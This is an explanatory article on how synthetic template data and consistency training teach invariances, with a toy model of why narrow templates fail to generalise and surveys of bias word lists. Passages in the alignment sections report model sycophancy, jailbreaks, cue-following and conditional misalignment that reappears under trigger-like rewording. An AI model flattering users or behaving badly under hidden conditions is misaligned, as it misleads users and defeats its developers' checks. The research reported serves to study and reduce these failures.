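# Template coverage and the generalization of invariances taught by synthetic data

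## How synthetic data teaches a model to ignore a detail

Language models and text classifiers learn from large collections of human writing, and they pick up unwanted habits, such as relying on details that are irrelevant to the task. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), the baseline classifier for abusive comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Similarly, chat models often abandon a correct answer after the user voices a wrong one.

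A common way to teach a model to ignore a detail, such as a gendered word, a religion or a user's stated opinion, is to train it further on examples where the detail varies but the right answer stays the same. The detail then doesn't help the model predict the answer. A program or another model writes these synthetic examples, usually by filling in the blanks in a few sentence templates, which makes them easy to produce but narrow in range. The trained model may have learned that the detail never matters, or only how to behave within those templates. Good results on more sentences from the same templates don't distinguish between these possibilities.

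### Invariance

A model is invariant to a detail if its output stays the same when that detail changes. Write f for the model, x for an input, and Φ(x) for a set of altered copies of x that differ from it only in the detail. Invariance is then the condition

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in Φ(x).

Models return numbers such as probabilities, so exact equality is unnecessary, and Garg and colleagues require only that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for a small tolerance ε. They also define the counterfactual gap, which is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the copies of each example and then over all examples. The gap is 0.96 for the two sentences above and would be zero if the model were fully invariant.

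The result depends on Φ, which someone has to write. Garg and colleagues built theirs from a list of 50 identity terms. A model could satisfy the equation for all 50 and still treat a fifty-first term differently. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a more demanding definition. Let X(z) be the text as it would have read had the detail taken the value z. The model is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. In the paper's example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not affect whether a program judges a review to be positive or negative. Under this definition, the judgment must also stay the same for every other cuisine, even if the change of cuisine would have altered other parts of the text. No one can check this directly, because nearly all of those texts do not exist,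 and a word list covers only a small sample of them.

The detail may also be relevant to the answer. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines a label-invariant alteration as one that leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. Many word swaps don't meet this definition. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and warn that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group. Training implements the developer's decision about which details to ignore, and in which sentences.

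### The original gender swap

Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced the method's usual name, counterfactual data augmentation, in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). One of their tasks was coreference resolution, working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. The models they tested linked some occupations more strongly to "he" and others to "she", following familiar stereotypes.

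A sentence in the training data might be "The doctor ran because he is late", with the answer that "doctor" and "he" refer to the same person. A program looks up each gendered word in a dictionary of pairs (he and she, actor and actress, king and queen) and adds a copy, "The doctor ran because she is late", with the answer that "doctor" and "she" refer to the same person. During training, a loss function measures how far the model's prediction for each sentence is from the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Because every sentence now has a gender-swapped copy with the same answer, the pronoun's gender carries no information about the answer, and a model that relies on it will do worse on one sentence in the pair.

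If D is the original data, made of inputs x with answers y, and c is the swap, the new data is D ∪ {(c(x), y)}. Each swapped input keeps its original answer. English grammar complicates the swap. Lu and colleagues did not change gendered words that referred to a named person, to avoid phrases like "King Elizabeth", and they used part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

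They applied this to a standard corpus of 2,408 documents. In one coreference model, the measure of occupational bias fell 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03, while accuracy held steady (67.2 before, 67.4 after). But they measured the bias with twenty sentence patterns, all of the form "The [occupation] did something because he was" followed by "tired", "late", "sad" or a similar word. The test was therefore narrower than the training data, which consisted of real documents with words swapped. Data made from templates usually has the opposite problem, because the training sentences are less varied than the situations in which people use the model.

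### Two ways to train on a pair

Lu and colleagues treated the altered copy as one more ordinary example. Suppose there are training inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ, that xᵢⱼ is the j-th altered copy of xᵢ, and that ℓ is the usual loss. Training by augmentation then minimizes

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(f(xᵢⱼ), yᵢ).

The alternative is a pairing loss, which compares the model's response to the copy with its response to the original:

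Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ d(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢⱼ)).

Here d is a distance measure and λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts. For d, Garg and colleagues use the difference between the classifier's raw scores for the two inputs, taken before conversion into probabilities. The general form in Yang and colleagues uses the distance between the model's internal representations of the two inputs. The pairing term does not include the answer yᵢ, so a developer can apply it to unlabeled text.

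Augmentation pushes both outputs towards the right answer, which may also make the model invariant, while the pairing loss trains for invariance directly. On real non-toxic comments with identity terms from the training list, Garg and colleagues measured a gap of 0.140 for the baseline, 0.127 after augmentation and 0.007 with a pairing loss at λ = 1. Both methods helped far less on identity terms held out of training.

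Yang and colleagues proved an advantage of this kind for linear regression. Suppose the input has d dimensions, the altered copies vary d_aug of them, and there are N examples with noise variance σ². If the copies are label-invariant and λ is large enough to force the two representations to match exactly, the expected excess error is (d − d_aug)σ²/N. Plain augmentation gives (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N, where d′ is between zero and d_aug. In one of their simulations, d is 30, N is 50, σ² is 1 and the copies vary 25 dimensions, so the matching constraint leaves an error of 5/50, or 0.1, and plain augmentation adds d′/50 to that. The constraint removes the 25 varied dimensions from the regression, which still has to estimate all 30 under plain augmentation.

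A language model is very different from a linear regression, so the sizes of the reductions will not carry over. But with either method, the formula gives a reduction only from dimensions that the copies vary, and that is a fair guide to what comes later.

### Counting templates

A template is a fixed text with blanks. The fixed part, the wording around the blanks, is the frame, and whatever goes into a blank is a filler. Here are three frames:

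- [NAME] has applied for the job.
- The manager spoke to [NAME] yesterday.
- We are still waiting for a reply from [NAME].

Three sentence frames filled with ten names yield 30 training examples and 3 phrasings. Filled with a thousand names, they yield 3,000 examples but still only 3 phrasings. Coverage is the range of fillers, frames, languages, media and situations in the data, and the number of examples is a poor guide to it. The 30-example data set covers ten names, three frames, one language, written text only, and no situation longer than a sentence.

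Real data sets also produce many examples from a few templates. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) presents a corpus of 8,640 English sentences, built from eleven templates, for testing whether programs that rate emotion treat people differently by gender or race. Seven templates combine one of 60 ways to refer to a person ("Latisha", "my uncle") with one of 20 emotion words, which makes 1,200 sentences each. The other four vary only the person and make 60 sentences each. Short, simple sentences suit this kind of testing because they isolate the word that changed. If the corpus were used for training, however, its 8,640 examples would provide only eleven phrasings.

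Templates also complicate testing. The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random portion of the data before training. If we did that with the 30 sentences above, the held-out portion would almost certainly use frames and names that also appear in the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that held-out data often has the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on it overstates how well the model works. Two of the sentiment classifiers in the study scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark, but changed their predictions 7.6% and 6.4% of the time when the researchers changed a place name in tweets about airlines.

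A held-out test here uses a kind of input that the developer deliberately kept out of training. Training on nine of the names and testing on the tenth measures generalization to new fillers, while training on two frames and testing on the third measures generalization to new frames.

### From word swaps to alignment

The recipe later moved into alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, where it joined the methods that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides these into three. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers word by word. Preference tuning works from comparisons: people or other models pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers of the preferred sort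 more likely. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training shifts the model towards what scored well. (Preference tuning often uses reinforcement learning too, with a scorer trained on the comparisons.)

An early target was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned on a fixed template in which the user's opinion varied and the correct answer did not. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used a method that doesn't require a correct answer. They had the model answer a plain question, added a cue to the question, such as a hint that the user favors option B, and then fine-tuned the model to give its earlier answer to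 the altered question. This method, called consistency training, also alters the question and keeps the label, but the label is the model's own answer to the plain question.

The same pair of prompts can be used in other kinds of training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared Chua's method with a pairing loss on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. Their loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on the cued prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one. They also tried preference tuning, with the answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and the answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. Against sycophancy, the activation loss did about as well as plain fine-tuning on the copies, so pairing did not show the clear advantage it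 had in the toxicity classifier. All these methods depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Otherwise, consistency training will spread the bad behavior, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered the data they used to train against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals).

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to treat matched political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, alike. A judge model gave the highest reward to useful answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample.

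### Where a taught invariance has to travel

Suppose a developer has used the three frames and ten names above to teach a model that an applicant's name should have no bearing on how it treats the application. In use, applications will include names outside those ten, and the original ten will appear in cover letters worded nothing like the frames. A letter may be in Swahili, or arrive as a scanned page or a voice message. The model may also be working alone through several hundred applications and find the name in a file it opens an hour into the job. New fillers, new frames, new languages, new media, and longer, more autonomous tasks each require a separate kind of generalization, and a fix that works for one can fail for another.

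*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration so far. It tested four kinds of consistency training on two small open models, always placing the cue (a suggested answer) before the question during training. Training reduced cue-following about as much for new wordings as for wordings like those in training, as long as the cue stayed ahead of the answer options. When the cue came after the options, most of the reduction usually disappeared. With the activation loss on the larger model, training removed 82% of harmful cue-following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after, counting only cues that the untrained model had followed at similar rates in both positions. The effect depended much less on position in one combination, reinforcement learning on the larger model. Training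 also had less effect on other types of cue, such as a planted earlier answer, than on the suggested answer. A developer who tested only new wordings would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to ignore cues in general.

Phan and colleagues had some success with new frames. After training on roughly 1,000 prompts, their model's score rose from 82% to 98% on an outside test of political even-handedness whose templates differ substantially from their own. However, their matched topics came from American and other Western politics, and their training and main test used single questions. They did not test a long conversation in which a user reveals a political opinion while asking about something else.

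## Why a model can fit templated data without learning the general rule

Suppose the developer with three frames and ten names trains until the model treats all ten applicants alike in all three frames. The training loss is now zero, so further training changes nothing. But at least three different rules are compatible with this result, and they diverge on new names and new frames. (The model could come to treat the ten names as synonyms if training merged its internal representations of them.)

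| Rule | Listed names, training frames | New name, training frame | Listed name, new frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name never matters | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| A name doesn't matter in these three frames | No gap | No gap | Gap |
| These ten names are synonyms | No gap | Gap | No gap |

A random held-out portion of the 30 sentences tests only the first of these columns, where all the rules agree.

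D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed similarly on ordinary held-out data but differently on stress tests.

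With templated data, the general rule scores as well in training as any other rule, but nothing in the loss favors it. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on its initial weights and how the training algorithm updates them. This differs from the more familiar problem in which a shortcut scores better in training, as when doctors' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions reveal the diagnosis.

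### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented quantities. Take two names that the untrained model treats differently, and write the gap between its outputs for them in frame k as

gₖ = d + eₖ.

All frames share the part d, while eₖ belongs to frame k alone. Before training, d is 1 and every eₖ is 0, so the gap is 1 everywhere. Training on K frames with a pairing loss minimizes

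(d + e₁)² + (d + e₂)² + … + (d + e_K)².

The loss is zero if d + eₖ = 0 in every training frame. This gives K equations in K + 1 unknowns, so d can take any value as long as each eₖ equals −d. If d = 0, the model has learned the general rule, but the loss is also zero if d is still 1 and each eₖ is −1. In that case, the model cancels the gap inside the training frames and keeps all of it elsewhere.

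Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope for eₖ is 2(d + eₖ), and the slope for d is the sum of those slopes over all K frames. The frames are alike, so d falls K times as fast as each eₖ. By the time each eₖ has reached −s, d has reached 1 − Ks, and the gap in the training frames is 1 − (K + 1)s. This is zero when s = 1/(K + 1), and training stops there, with

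d = 1/(K + 1) and eₖ = −1/(K + 1).

In an unseen frame, e is still 0, so the gap is d. The gap is 0.5 after training on one frame, 0.25 after three and 0.1 after nine.

The toy example is a case of a known result for linear regression, which *Direction Matters* (2020) explains. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent cannot move in a direction perpendicular to all of them, and it ends at the solution closest to its starting point. Here the squared distance from the start to the general rule is 1, however many frames there are. The squared distance to the rule that applies only inside the frames is K, because that rule needs a separate correction for each frame. With one frame, the two rules are equally close and training ends halfway between them, but each added frame puts the narrow rule farther away.

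Adding more examples per frame doesn't change the result. A thousand copies of one frame multiply its term in the loss by a thousand, which speeds up training, but the equation d + eₖ = 0 stays the same, and so does the nearest solution.

A new language or medium may use the shared part only with some weight r. Suppose its gap also starts at 1, with r of that coming from d and 1 − r from a part of its own that the English text never touches. After training on K English frames, the remaining gap is

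r/(K + 1) + (1 − r) = 1 − rK/(K + 1).

The gap never falls below 1 − r. If r is 0.5, the gap is 0.55 with nine English frames and would still be 0.5 with a million.

All these numbers are for the case where the shared part and the frame-specific parts are equally easy to change. If the frame-specific parts count s times as much, so that the gap is d + s·eₖ, the gap in an unseen frame becomes s²/(s² + K). With s = 3, the gap after training on nine frames is 0.5 instead of 0.1. With s = 1/3, training on a single frame reduces it to 0.1. So the number of frames a developer needs depends heavily on how the model already represents frames, which we can't learn from the toy.

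### What the toy leaves out

Pretraining is the most important omission. A language model has already been trained on a vast number of paraphrases, and if it represents them in much the same way, the frame-specific parts of its representations are weak and training on a narrow data set may generalize well. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated probability distribution, always with the same prompt template. It then tested them on prompts that reworded the request as a question, put an irrelevant sentence about the weather before it, or gave the parameters in JSON. Every fine-tuned model had lower error on its worst wording than the original model had on its best. The smallest Qwen models were the most sensitive to wording. One had an error of 1.10 with JSON and between 0.53 and 0.73 with the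 other wordings.

This was a favorable case because the models were learning a skill that the prompt explicitly asked for. When the goal is instead to train away an unwanted habit, models may revert to it in settings far from the training data, because the habit also comes from pretraining.

Fine-tuning can also make behavior outside the training data worse, whereas in the toy example the gap in an unseen frame can only shrink. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning of image models with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only the final layer. Over ten pairs of data sets, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on data like the training data and 59% on shifted data, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. They explain the difference with a proof for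 two-layer linear networks. Fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the training inputs span, and the final layer adapts to the changed features, so it fits the unchanged ones badly.

The toy also omits early stopping, but adding it wouldn't solve this, because d falls throughout training and stopping early would leave a larger gap. Kumar and colleagues found that when the pretrained features were good, their fine-tuned models didn't match linear probing on strongly shifted data at any point in training. Training the final layer first and then the whole network gave accuracy on shifted data 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

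The toy model is also linear, and every frame in it is either in the training data or entirely new. A real network learns its features during training, and a new frame can resemble an old one enough that part of the correction learned for the old frame also applies to the new one. This helps with close paraphrases even if the network hasn't learned the general rule, so they are a poor test of whether it has.

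### Does invariance learned from augmentation hold elsewhere?

Most of the theory concerns images, where the alterations (such as quarter turns) form a group, meaning that any two combine into another in the set and each can be undone. A developer can therefore apply every alteration to every training example, which is called full augmentation.

There are strong positive results for full augmentation. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that the average prediction of many infinitely wide networks respects the symmetry for every possible input, including inputs nothing like the training data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) extends this to networks of finite width and to randomly sampled alterations. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) proves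 that, for single networks made only of matrix multiplications, full augmentation has the same best solution as a network with the invariance built in. A pairing penalty reaches that solution only in the limit of infinite penalty weight.

The assumptions behind these proofs don't fit a language model trained on templates. Nordenfors and Flinth require the networks' starting weights to be random in a way that favors no version of the input. In the toy, this means the average gap starts at zero and training keeps it there, whereas a pretrained model starts with d = 1. Duan and Montúfar assume that the training inputs span every input direction. In the toy, that would supply the missing equation and make d = 0 the only solution. A list of names is also not a group, and no developer can write out all the names or all the sentences around them.

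With less complete data, a network can learn to give the right answers without learning the general rule. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits at four orientations. A network trained with augmentation reached 94.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 94.6% of a network with the invariance built in. But its raw scores still changed a great deal when a digit was rotated, with an invariance error of 98.6 compared with zero for the built-in version. It had learned separate features for each orientation that happened to lead to the same answer. When the researchers gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, the invariance deteriorated quickly, even though the rotations were the same four as in training. In template terms, this tests listed fillers (the rotations) in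 new frames (the blended pictures).

Adding a pairing loss on the raw scores cut the error measure to 0.02, and the invariance persisted after the change to clothing. The loss also lowered accuracy by about six points, to 87.9%. The networks trained with it became less sensitive to every kind of change in the input, so the invariance may have persisted partly because of a general insensitivity that a developer would not want.

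Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks trained on an alteration of some classes extend it to the rest. They trained three standard kinds of network on digits at eight angles, leaving out the upright images of one digit. Accuracy on those missing images was far lower than on ordinary held-out images. More than 1,000 passes through the data didn't improve it, but using more angles did. According to their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, a network classifies a missing view correctly if its training data include views close enough to it and the classes are far enough apart. The theory also implies that upright images of the other nine digits don't help. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their designers did not build in. This is a strong conclusion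 to draw from networks trained from scratch on digits, and pretrained language models may do better.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found the same weakness in data sets of Japanese characters, where the largest class had 4,828 images and the smallest had 5. They rotated each image at random, or changed its background or stroke thickness. Classifiers were much more invariant to these changes in the large classes. Showing images from the small classes more often helped somewhat but didn't remove the difference. The difference also appeared when every class had the same number of original images and the larger classes only had more altered versions of them, so the variety of alterations mattered more than the number of originals. Training a second model to reproduce the alterations and applying it to the small classes made the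 classifier more invariant there.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on several phrasings of each task. One version added a pairing loss on the models' output probabilities. On the Llama models, this produced the closest agreement between phrasings of any method for the tasks and phrasings used in training, but the advantage disappeared on unseen tasks with unseen phrasings. Because the tasks and phrasings changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the new phrasings alone contributed. Training on more phrasings improved all the measures, with shrinking gains, and no single phrasing worked as well as using all of them.

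Sadrieh also looked at the gradients from each phrasing separately. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs. Updating each parameter only with the gradients that had the majority sign roughly halved the variation between phrasings in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. One plausible reason is that an update in the same direction across phrasings is more likely to change something they share. The benefit disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by adjusting a small add-on to the weights.

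### Why ordinary data can't settle the matter

A developer might try to check for invariance without writing altered copies by comparing a model's scores for different groups in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues proved that a model that is counterfactually invariant to a detail must pass a test of this kind. Its scores must have the same distribution for every value of the detail, either across all examples or among examples with the same right answer, depending on what causes what in the data.

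A model can pass a statistical test for invariance without being invariant. For example, a program might give high scores to women who mention travel in their cover letters and to men who don't. If half of each group mentions travel, men and women receive the same distribution of scores, yet changing any applicant's gender would reverse their score. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that such tests put no limit on how far a model can be from counterfactual invariance.

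### How contrast teaches a condition

The toy assumed that every training frame was a corrected one. Developers often mix in ordinary examples to preserve a model's other skills, and if the original model wrote the answers, they may preserve the unwanted habit too. Suppose the mix includes M ordinary frames whose answers keep the old gap of 1. Training now requires d + e = 0 in the K corrected frames and d + e = 1 in the M ordinary ones. The nearest solution leaves a gap in an unseen frame of

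d = (M + 1)/(M + K + 1).

Training on nine corrected frames alone leaves a gap d of 0.1. Adding 90 ordinary frames raises the gap to 0.91, because the contrast teaches the model to ignore the name only in the corrected frames. If the developer also corrected the 90 ordinary frames, the gap would be 0.01. Ordinary examples that don't involve names would not affect d.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that contrast can tie an unwanted behavior to an incidental feature of the training data. They trained models on examples associated with some trait, all of which shared such a feature. Training on these examples alone had little effect. When they added clean examples of the same kind, with neither the feature nor the trait, the models showed the trait when the feature was present and rarely otherwise. Clean examples worked best when they closely resembled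 the others in task and format.

Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation. When the task and the incidental feature always occur together, the data don't show which one goes with the trait, and training mostly links the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link, so training links the trait to the incidental feature instead. The experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier. The regression model doesn't explain why the choice of training algorithm also affected the results. They did not test corrections like the name example, but the same reasoning applies if the trait is the corrected behavior and the incidental feature is the wording of a template.

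Good examples can also have too narrow an effect on larger models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data that normally causes broad misbehavior, and tried to prevent or repair the damage with helpful, harmless chat data. The models then behaved well, or nearly so, on standard test questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the harmful training data, the misbehavior returned, even after further training on 10,000 good examples.

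Conditions of this kind also arise by accident in commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues describe how developers assemble training data from separate collections, and how models can treat the incidental wording and format of each collection as cues. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers traced similar failures in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to patterns in particular collections. They also took prompts that had caused failures in several models and reworded each one 20 times, but the failure rate fell only slightly. The cues were therefore broader than exact wording, and a condition learned from templates could likewise cover many paraphrases of those templates.

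## New words in the same sentences: demographic word lists

Putting a new word in a familiar sentence template is the smallest step away from the training data. Research on demographic bias offers many tests of this step. Its methods usually start from word lists, and no list contains every word for a group of people.

### Thirty-five trained terms and twelve new ones

Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks to classify toxicity, using about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or not. Words like "gay" appear relatively often in toxic comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. The researchers used 35 of their 50 identity terms in training and held out 12. They used the other three, which were two-word terms, only in testing. They then measured the counterfactual gap on short non-toxic comments from a different forum.

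They compared augmentation and the pairing loss with masking, which replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. The classifier can then tell that a comment mentions an identity, but not which one.

| Method | Gap on trained terms | Gap on held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pairing loss, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
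| Pairing loss, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Pairing loss, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The strongest pairing loss removed almost 99% of the gap on trained terms but only 16% on held-out terms. Augmentation removed 9% and 4%, respectively. Strengthening the pairing loss from λ = 0.05 to λ = 5 reduced the trained gap from 0.071 to 0.002, but the held-out gap only from 0.078 to 0.076. Overall accuracy was about the same for every method, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the trained terms would have thought the problem was fixed.

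The toxicity scores for one frame show how differently the methods work. "Christian" was a held-out term, and the other four were in training.

| Some people are... | No method | Masking | Augmentation | Pairing loss, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
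| Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Masking gives all four trained sentences a score of 0.61, which counts as toxic at the usual threshold of 0.5. It also widens the difference between "Jewish" and "Christian" from 0.24 to 0.45, because only one of those words was on the training list. Augmentation leaves a difference of 0.71 between "gay" and "straight". The pairing loss brings all five sentences to about the same low score, including the one with the held-out word. This is a better result than the held-out average would suggest, so one well-chosen sentence is not enough to judge a method.

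### How the classifier closed the gap

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The average similarity between identity terms was 0.25 in the untreated classifier and 0.87 after training with the strongest pairing loss, which means the classifier had largely stopped distinguishing the terms.

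This is close to the "synonyms" rule in the earlier ten-names example. A word that isn't on the list keeps its own vector and most of its old associations. Another result in the paper fits this explanation. When Garg and colleagues applied the pairing loss only to non-toxic comments, the gap on toxic comments also fell, from 0.241 to 0.029. The listed words had become nearly interchangeable in those comments too.

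Pretrained language models already represent many words as related, so a correction may spread more easily from one to another. *BiasEdit* (2025) tested this with a method that edits a model's weights until it assigns equal probability to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The test replaced the original demographic terms with synonyms from a dictionary database. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model assigns higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50% means no preference. Across four models and three attributes (gender, race and religion), the score moved closer to 50% in 8 of 12 cases. Llama 3 8B improved on all three attributes, while Mistral 7B got worse on gender (from 48% to 58%) and religion (from 54% to 58%). Synonyms are also about the easiest new words to test, and a group that the training data never mentions would be a harder test.

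### Where word lists run out

The lists have far more words for some attributes than for others. The English list in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) has about a hundred gendered words, 18 words for religion and ten for race. The religion words cover only Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and half of the race words are place names.

Many of the missing words are hard to add because they have other meanings. *GRADIEND* (2025) points out that "Christian" can be a religion or a first name. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) reports that some researchers have left "Black" and "white" out of their lists because the words usually refer to colors. Other terms don't correspond one to one. To turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", a program has to change two words together, and Garg and colleagues note that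 masking single words can't do this.

Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, collected errors caused by swapping words with a widely used dictionary of gendered words. In a woman's biography, "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The dictionary lacked "herself", so another biography described a man "teaching herself some Python". It included many first names but not all, and one swapped sentence read "When she was just a kid, Mark had a strong passion for music." A model trained on such sentences may learn to ignore gender only in text with telltale mistakes.

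A longer dictionary could fix most of these errors, but text can also convey identity without any word that belongs on a list. In *Intervention Lens* (2024), Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short biographies. They measured the gap between genders in how often the classifiers found the right profession, combined over 28 professions. The gap was 14.3 percentage points with the original biographies and 11.2 points after they removed pronouns and other overt signs of gender from the training text. Almost four fifths of the gap therefore remained without the words that a dictionary would swap.

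### When the answer should change

Adding words to a list also adds sentences in which the swap should change the answer. Garg and colleagues expected these asymmetric cases to be rarer among non-toxic comments, since a comment that is toxic only because it attacks a vulnerable group usually stops being toxic when the group changes. But a swap can also make a harmless comment toxic, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

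They tried to avoid the problem by applying the pairing loss only to non-toxic comments, but this failed because the classifier's representations of the words had become so similar. A classifier that represents "gay" and "straight" in nearly the same way can hardly recognize that only one is a common insult.

To see whether the strongest pairing loss made detection worse, they compared the classifier trained with it to the untreated one on toxic comments that contained identity terms. The treated classifier missed 83 comments that the untreated one had caught, 27 of which one of the researchers judged to be asymmetric. The treated classifier also caught 20 that the untreated one had missed, none of them asymmetric. The average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112, although the corresponding difference for non-toxic comments fell from 0.084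 to 0.041.

Whether a case is asymmetric can depend on how the labels are defined. Qian and colleagues give the example of hate speech. Some definitions count only attacks on minority or marginalized groups, so a hateful comment about women may no longer qualify when it is changed to be about men. Other definitions cover any attack based on a protected characteristic such as gender, so the label should stay the same. Swaps can also make a true statement false. Qian and colleagues' program changed Queen Victoria to King Victor, who never existed. That error is harmless in a sentiment task but not in training data for a misinformation detector.

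A zero gap is therefore the wrong target for a data set that mixes symmetric and asymmetric pairs. The developer has to separate the two types of pair first, and so far this has required human judgment about each kind of sentence.

### Longer lists and learned rewriters

*Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) expands a word list automatically. The method starts with ten pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and uses word embeddings, which are vectors that place words with similar uses close together. It finds the ten words closest to each word in a pair and combines the two sets into up to 100 candidate pairs. It keeps a candidate if the 500 nearest neighbors of its two words overlap enough. The paper's examples for "man" and "woman" include "father" and "mother", but also less sensible pairs like "guy"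 and "wife".

On a hate speech data set, a pairing loss with the longer list cut the gap from 0.067 to 0.012. The test used the same longer list, so this result only covers terms seen in training. The classifier trained on only the ten original pairs is more informative, since most of the test pairs were presumably new to it. Its gap fell to 0.047, a 30% reduction, compared with 82% for the longer list. Longer lists help with the words they add, but these figures give no reason to expect much improvement on other words.

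A learned rewriter replaces the dictionary with a language model that can change the whole passage. Qian and colleagues paid 524 people to rewrite passages so that a person's gender, race or age changed, then trained a model on the resulting 98,583 pairs of originals and rewrites. Given a passage, a word in it and a target group, the model changes that word and the others that depend on it. When the researchers asked it to make an eleven-year-old narrator a young adult, it wrote "twenty years old" and changed "most boys my age" to "most men my age". Its rewrites scored 86.7 on a standard measure of overlap with human rewrites, compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based programs.

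This extends the coverage to names, non-binary pronouns, consistent grammar and ways of expressing age that are hard to list. However, the program still uses a list to find the words to change, so it leaves passages without any listed words unchanged. About 70% of the human rewrites concerned gender, because English pronouns mark gender but not race or age.

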